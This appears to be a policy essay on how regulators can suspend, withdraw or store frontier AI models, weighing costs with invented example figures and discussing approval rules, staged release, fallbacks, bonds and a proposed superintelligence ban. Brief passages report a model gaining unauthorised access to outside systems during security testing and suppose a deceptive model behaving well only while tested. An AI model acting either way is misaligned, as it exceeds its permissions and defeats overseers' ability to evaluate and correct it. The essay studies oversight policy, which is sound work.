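It isn't obvious which description fits an AI developer. Shareholders with many other investments may care mainly about the average outcome. Founders probably have much more of their wealth in the company, and they often control it. Dina reports that Anthropic's prospectus gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. If founders dislike risk, a small chance of losing the company's best model could influence them more than the studies of street crime suggest. But people who start AI companies may be unusually willing to take risks.

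The evidence from companies is thinner. Gray and Deily found that stricter enforcement made steel plants comply more, but this finding rests mainly on how often regulators acted. It therefore supports frequent inspections and penalties, but cannot show whether a few very harsh penalties would have worked as well. The regulators' routine actions also did not resemble removing a company's main product.

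Extreme penalties have another drawback when offenders differ in wealth. In *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, Polinsky and Shavell (1991) found that the best fine is then generally less than the wealth of the richest offenders, and may be less than the wealth of most offenders. The result concerns fines on individuals, but it gives a regulator some reason not to set the penalty for every developer at the level that would ruin the largest.

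### Growing out of reach

If officials are reluctant to remove widely used models, a developer can protect itself by growing. On the exponential curve, raising the loss from removal from $5 billion to $20 billion reduces the developer's expected loss by about $1.5 billion. The protection alone would justify spending up to that much on discounts for new customers. A developer whose loss from removal would be only $1 billion has reason to grow through the middle range as quickly as it can, because moderate growth increases its expected loss.

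An AI company's customer base can easily multiply during an investigation. According to Dina, more than 11,900 customers were paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year by the time of its prospectus, up from about 950 a year earlier. If a regulator had opened a case at the start of that year and finished it at the end, withdrawing Anthropic's models would have caused the public a much larger loss than when the case began.

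These numbers are not evidence of a motive, because any company would welcome such growth. Customers also do not always stay. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a dispute with the company over military use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three compete with Anthropic for users. A large customer base protects a developer much less if those customers already have accounts with its rivals.

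### Hiding incidents

A threat of removal can also discourage developers from reporting what goes wrong. From January, New York will require large developers to report a qualifying safety incident within 72 hours, and the attorney general can sue those that make false statements or fail to report (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

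If reporting an incident raises the chance of an $11 billion withdrawal by one percentage point, the report costs the developer $110 million on average. The fine for a first failure to report is at most $1 million. Even if the state were certain to discover the failure, the fine alone would make reporting worthwhile only if the report raised the chance of withdrawal by less than about one in 11,000.

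A regulator can strengthen the incentive to report incidents by treating concealed ones more harshly. Suppose an honest report raises the chance of withdrawal by one percentage point, and the regulator discovers one concealed incident in five. Discovered concealment then has to raise that chance by more than five points to make reporting the safer choice for the developer. The regulator can't promise to leave a dangerous model in service to reward honesty, but it can waive the fine or, where delay is safe, allow more time for a repair.

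Developers also have reasons unrelated to AI regulators for disclosing problems. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes incidents in which its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. Investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out something important, so staying silent carries a legal risk. Outsiders may also find the problem first, as Amazon did with Fable 5.

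A developer that never looks for misuse will have less to report. Anthropic looked, and estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who had broken its usage policy or terms. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least twelve times the highest fine the EU could have imposed on it that year. Some of those violations may have been trivial, but a less careful company could keep such customers for longer and truthfully say it knew of no problem.

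### Publishing the weights

A developer can't recall a model once its weights are public, so a strong threat of withdrawal could encourage developers to publish them. This would rarely make sense for a company that earns its money by selling access to its model, because anyone could then run the model without paying. The company would give up much of its income for certain to avoid a chance of losing it. Anthropic, for example, would have to think withdrawal very likely before it saw publishing as a good way to protect itself.

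The temptation to publish a model's weights is stronger for a developer that earns little from selling access. It might make its money from advertising or chips, or want to take customers from a rival that charges for its model. Such a company may already be close to publishing, and the threat of an order against a hosted model could lead it to do so. A regulator that acts only against hosted models would then be hardest on the developers that kept the ability to turn their models off.

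## Decisions made before a model is in wide use

Stopping a model harms the public least before customers have built anything on it, so a regulator can avoid much of the commitment problem by deciding early. It can also make a later order less harmful, for instance by having customers try a substitute while the original still works. Developers, researchers and legislators have proposed versions of both approaches, but in late 2026 most were still voluntary or stalled in Congress.

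Suppose a flaw in a model helps criminals break into computers, causing $300 million of harm a month until somebody repairs it. The developer plans to sell the model for 18 months. The repair takes one month, but a suspension lasts three because the developer spends the other two finding out what the regulator will accept. These figures are invented.

If a tester finds the flaw before release, the suspension only delays the launch. The delay prevents $5.4 billion of harm and costs society $300 million, because the first customers would have gained $100 million a month from the model. If the suspension comes a week after release, early customers also have to undo some work, which raises the cost to $400 million.

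After a year, a suspension leaves users $800 million a month worse off than they would be with the model, even after they arrange substitutes at short notice, and they spend another $1.6 billion on switching. The suspension now costs $4 billion and prevents only $1.8 billion of harm, because the model had just six months left on sale. A regulator that considered this case alone would leave the flawed model in service.

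### Approval before release

Under an approval rule, a developer can't release a model until the regulator agrees, as with a new drug. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought simply copying drug regulation would suit frontier models poorly. A model is harder to define than a pill, because many companies are involved in developing and using it, and nobody can reliably estimate the odds of some possible harms. Carpenter and Ezell expected better tests and experience with other AI rules to ease some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their work, is more favourable to approval rules but makes seven recommendations to pursue before anyone applies them to frontier models.

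The White House briefly considered pre-release approval of AI models in May 2026. Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which developers would release models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But people briefed on the talks said the review might not include the power to stop a launch (eWeek's *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch*). The White House backed away from the proposal after 72 hours, according to the AI education company SmarterX. The order that Trump signed in June ruled out mandatory approval.

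On 10 June, two days before the government suspended his company's newest models, Amodei called for compulsory testing by outside experts. Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports that he also said the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks. The company's proposal, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover models that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, but only if the company earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

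Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a model but would not require its approval before release. A dangerous model would therefore reach the market if the agency had not finished its work in time, whereas an approval rule would delay even a safe model until the agency had finished.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closer to requiring approval before deployment. It would bar developers from deploying advanced models that had not gone through a federal testing programme under the energy secretary. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill as still in committee, with a minimum fine of $1 million for each day of violation. A leading developer earns far more than that in a day, so a court would have to set the fine well above the minimum to make an unapproved launch unprofitable.

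Critics suspect that large developers want such rules to keep competitors out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's essay would bring this accusation. Anthropic's thresholds exempt small companies, which partly answers it. But a newcomer trying to catch up would come under the rules once it spent $1 billion on research, possibly well before it earned much.

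Approval also delays every model, sound or flawed. In the example, a two-month review would cost the first customers $200 million per model. If one model in ten had a flaw like this and the review caught half of them, it would save an average of $255 million per model, slightly more than the delay would cost. If only one in twenty had such a flaw, the saving would fall to about $128 million, less than the cost of the delay. These figures apply only if nobody would otherwise find the flaw until it was too late to act. Reviews are easier to justify for models with abilities that no earlier model had, because serious flaws are more likely in those models.

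### Staged release

Some flaws appear only after release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons, including that attackers try things testers did not and that software developers extend a model's abilities by connecting it to other tools. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

Staged release limits how many people depend on a model while these flaws are being found. The developer starts with a small group of customers and admits more only after passing a checkpoint, such as an outside review of every incident so far. O'Brien and colleagues list limits that a developer could use, including caps on the number of users and applications that run on the model. If a cap held use at its first-week level for three months, stopping the model because of a flaw found at the end of that time would still cost only about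 $400 million.

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages. It published a small version in February, watched for misuse, and published the full version in November. It could not reverse any of these releases because it was publishing the weights. Developers that host their models can return to an earlier stage. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to trusted organisations from the start. In the United States, developers still choose whether to restrict a release in these ways.

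A cautious developer that caps access to its model loses revenue, while its rivals sign up the customers it turns away. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by setting the same checkpoints for every frontier developer, though customers would still wait longer for useful models. A small release also does less to limit harm that a single malicious user could cause, so checkpoints can't replace testing for weapons-related abilities.

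### Withdrawal plans with a tested fallback

O'Brien and colleagues were early in asking developers to plan for withdrawing a model after release. They warned that developers would become less willing to withdraw models as customers came to depend on them. Microsoft had shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had shut down its scientific model Galactica after three days, before many customers could build on either.

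The plan begins before release. The developer decides what evidence would trigger a restriction, names the people who can order one, and writes contracts that allow it to restrict or withdraw the model. It also arranges a fallback, such as a less capable model or a human operator, for each customer whose work affects public safety. Withdrawal is the last of several options, after measures such as filtering outputs or banning certain users. A developer that withdraws the model can keep it offline until an independent reviewer approves its return.

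The developer can sometimes leave access open for customers it has vetted in advance, such as emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues describe a case where this would fail because attackers are skilled enough to break into the vetted customers' accounts. Those customers would then need the fallback too.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the recommendation and adds that developers need continuous monitoring to know when a trigger has been reached. Developers have little reason to do this alone, since a company that pulls its model can lose customers to one that doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives. The state laws on frontier AI require published safety frameworks, but a developer can publish one without ever having moved a customer to a fallback.

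An unrehearsed plan may fail when it is needed, as bank regulators found with living wills. A developer could test its plan by sending a small share of each customer's requests to the fallback for an hour every month and recording what breaks. Suppose these tests cut users' losses during a suspension in the example from $800 million to $500 million a month, and the cost of switching from $1.6 billion to $400 million. A three-month suspension after a year would then cost $1.9 billion, only slightly more than the harm it prevents.

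The choice of fallback model matters as much as the testing. An older model from the same developer is the cheapest to keep ready, but a single order could cover both models. For serious uses, the fallback should be a separately trained model, which in practice often means a competitor's.

### Customers with several suppliers

Customers can make their own exit plans, as lawyers advised them to do after the June suspension. Few laws require such plans, but since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has obliged banks and insurers to have them for technology suppliers that support their critical work. Regulators of hospitals or power companies could adopt similar rules without waiting for a general law on AI.

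The remaining suppliers also need enough computing capacity. If n suppliers have equal shares of the market and one drops out, each of the others has to serve

1/(n − 1)

more customers than before. With three suppliers that means 50% more, and with six it means 20% more. Frontier developers already compete for chips, so a surge of 50% in a week could force them to ration access. They could serve hospitals first and make less urgent users wait.

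Keeping a second supplier costs money every year but helps only if the first one fails. Businesses tend to reduce this cost by preparing only for their most important tasks, which is sensible because those tasks cause most of the damage when they stop. Suppose customers accounting for half of the model's use have a tested backup, so that users as a whole lose $600 million a month and spend $900 million on switching. Suspending the model after a year would then cost $2.7 billion, which is a third less than before but still too much for the regulator to act.

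Every customer with a backup makes a suspension less damaging to the public, and therefore slightly more likely. If customers could all agree to go without backups, they might protect the model they prefer. But each customer is too small to affect the regulator's decision, so each still does better with a backup.

### Suspensions with published conditions

A regulator can shorten a suspension by stating what would end it. In the example, two of the three months are spent working out what the regulator wants. If it had published its conditions beforehand, the suspension would last one month and cost $2.4 billion after a year, which is $1.6 billion less. This saving requires no new technology and no effort from customers.

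Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that American officials went over a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but would not publish it. Those companies may now have a better idea of what the government expects than their smaller competitors, outside researchers and customers do. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to each company.

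One reason for secrecy is that developers could train a model to pass a known test without making it safer. Examiners solve the same problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. A regulator could likewise publish the ability it is worried about, the level that would be unacceptable and who will do the testing, but change the questions each time.

A regulator can't write conditions in advance for a danger that nobody has thought of, but it could still commit to a timetable. For example, it could promise to give the developer its technical evidence within three days and a list of required changes within ten. The suspension would lapse if the regulator missed either deadline. Officials might then release a dangerous model because they were late with the paperwork, but letting a judge extend the suspension would deal with most such cases.

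### Storing the weights

A regulator that withdraws a model can order the developer to encrypt the weights and divide the key among several parties, so that no single party can restore the model. This gives the regulator an alternative to erasing the weights or leaving them in the developer's hands.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to divide a key in 1979. Let the key be a number s, choose a random number a, and calculate

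f(x) = s + ax.

The developer receives f(1), the regulator f(2) and an independent custodian f(3). Any two of these parts are enough to recover the key, s. For instance, the developer and the regulator can compute it as 2f(1) − f(2). If s is 17 and a is 5, the three parts are 22, 27 and 32, and twice 22 minus 27 gives 17. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a very large prime number, so a single part reveals nothing about the key.

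The court's power under the Copyright Act to impound infringing copies during a case is probably the closest equivalent in existing law to ordering that a model be stored, though no court has publicly used it on a frontier model. Storage suits cases where the evidence is disputed or a repair seems possible. It would also preserve the model for investigators, who may want to know how it acquired a dangerous ability.

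The main objection to storing the weights is that thieves might steal them, but deleting them makes a mistake very expensive. If the regulator in the example erased the model after a year, the developer would have little reason to spend months retraining a model it was about to replace. Users would lose $800 million a month for the remaining six months, and the total cost would rise to $6.4 billion.

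### Bonds and insurance

A bond would make the developer set money aside before release to pay for a possible withdrawal. Since 1977, American law has required coal mine operators to guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they start digging. An AI developer's bond could pay customers' switching costs, which come to $1.6 billion after a year in the example. The cost to society would stay at $4 billion, but hospitals and small firms would have less reason to lobby against a withdrawal order.

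The bond could start small and grow with the number of customers. Each new customer would then add to the money at risk, which would offset some of the advantage a developer gains by becoming too widely used to remove. A fixed bond would be much harder on new companies, which might not be able to raise even a few hundred million dollars. Regulators should also require real money or an outside guarantor. Some states let large coal companies rely on their own financial strength in place of a bond, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

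Insurance is better suited to the harm a model does to outsiders. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued that developers of dangerous systems should be required to carry liability insurance. Because an insurer would have to pay for the harm, it would have reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more for poor ones. But a catastrophe could exceed any one insurer's capacity, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus, and developers couldn't meet the requirement if no insurer sold the cover.

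American nuclear insurance is a partial model for covering losses from AI accidents. Reactor operators buy what private insurance they can, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute to a shared fund. A similar fund for AI would make careful developers pay for a careless one, which is unfair but would give developers a strong interest in each other's safety. With so few frontier developers, the fund would also be much smaller than the worst losses it might have to cover. Bonds that pay for moving customers off a withdrawn model need far less money, because that cost is limited and fairly easy to estimate.

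### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would ban AI systems that outperform people at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). If a ban passes before anyone sells such a system, no customers lose access to it, and officials do not have to compare losses as they do under the laws on removing models.

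The bill would also affect models that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another concerns hacking. Reason opposes the bill, but its strongest evidence that current models would be covered comes from the sponsors, who said in their press release that these models can automate research and hack into computers.

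The word "possess" makes the ban much harsher than a withdrawal, because a developer that took such a model off the market would still possess the weights. Even sealed storage could be illegal. Under an early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence. That suggests a developer could keep an existing model by removing the banned capabilities. But unlearning is still unreliable, so the ban would probably work as a deletion order for many frontier models, without the balancing test that a court would normally apply.

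The bill would separately pause work on systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Stan reports that companies would then need a charter to build or sell them. Advanced systems would also need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

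Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and can see a case for a temporary pause, even a long one. He objects to a permanent ban that applies only in the United States, since other countries could continue development. The sponsors answer that the bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British lawmakers have their own bill, but bills in two countries are still far from a worldwide ban.

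Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly designs better AI, which he thought some Republicans might support. A narrower ban would be easier to keep in force. If the full version took away models that hundreds of millions of people use, users' complaints would reach Congress immediately, and Congress could amend the law as it did for the Tellico Dam. A ban limited to systems that nobody yet uses would face that pressure only from developers and investors, at least at first.

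### Acting against a model already in wide use

The table puts the different arrangements side by side for the flaw in the example.

| Cost of stopping the model, in billions of dollars | Found before release | Found after a week | Found after a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three-month suspension, no preparation | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Half of use has a backup supplier | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Published conditions, one-month suspension | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
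| Tested fallback for every customer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Tested fallback and published conditions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weights erased | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| **Harm prevented** | **5.4** | **5.3** | **1.8** |

Before release and in the first week after it, even erasing the weights would be worthwhile, after counting $400 million for retraining and a six-month delay. A suspension achieves the same result at much lower cost. After a year, an order is worth issuing only if there are both a tested fallback and published conditions. The two work well together because the fallback reduces the cost of switching and of each month offline, while the conditions reduce the number of months offline.

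Approval and staged release help only with flaws found before a model is in wide use. To prepare for flaws found later, a regulator with the power of approval could require the developer to have a working fallback before launch, or at a checkpoint before lifting a cap. The developer is much more likely to agree then, when it needs permission to sell, than after it has millions of customers.

The regulator then has to make sure the fallback still works as the customer base grows. A developer might skip the monthly tests or let the fallback fall behind what customers need. A threat to withdraw the model over a missed test would be hard to believe. A ban on signing up new customers until the developer passed the test would be far more credible, because existing customers would keep their service and the developer would lose sales every day.
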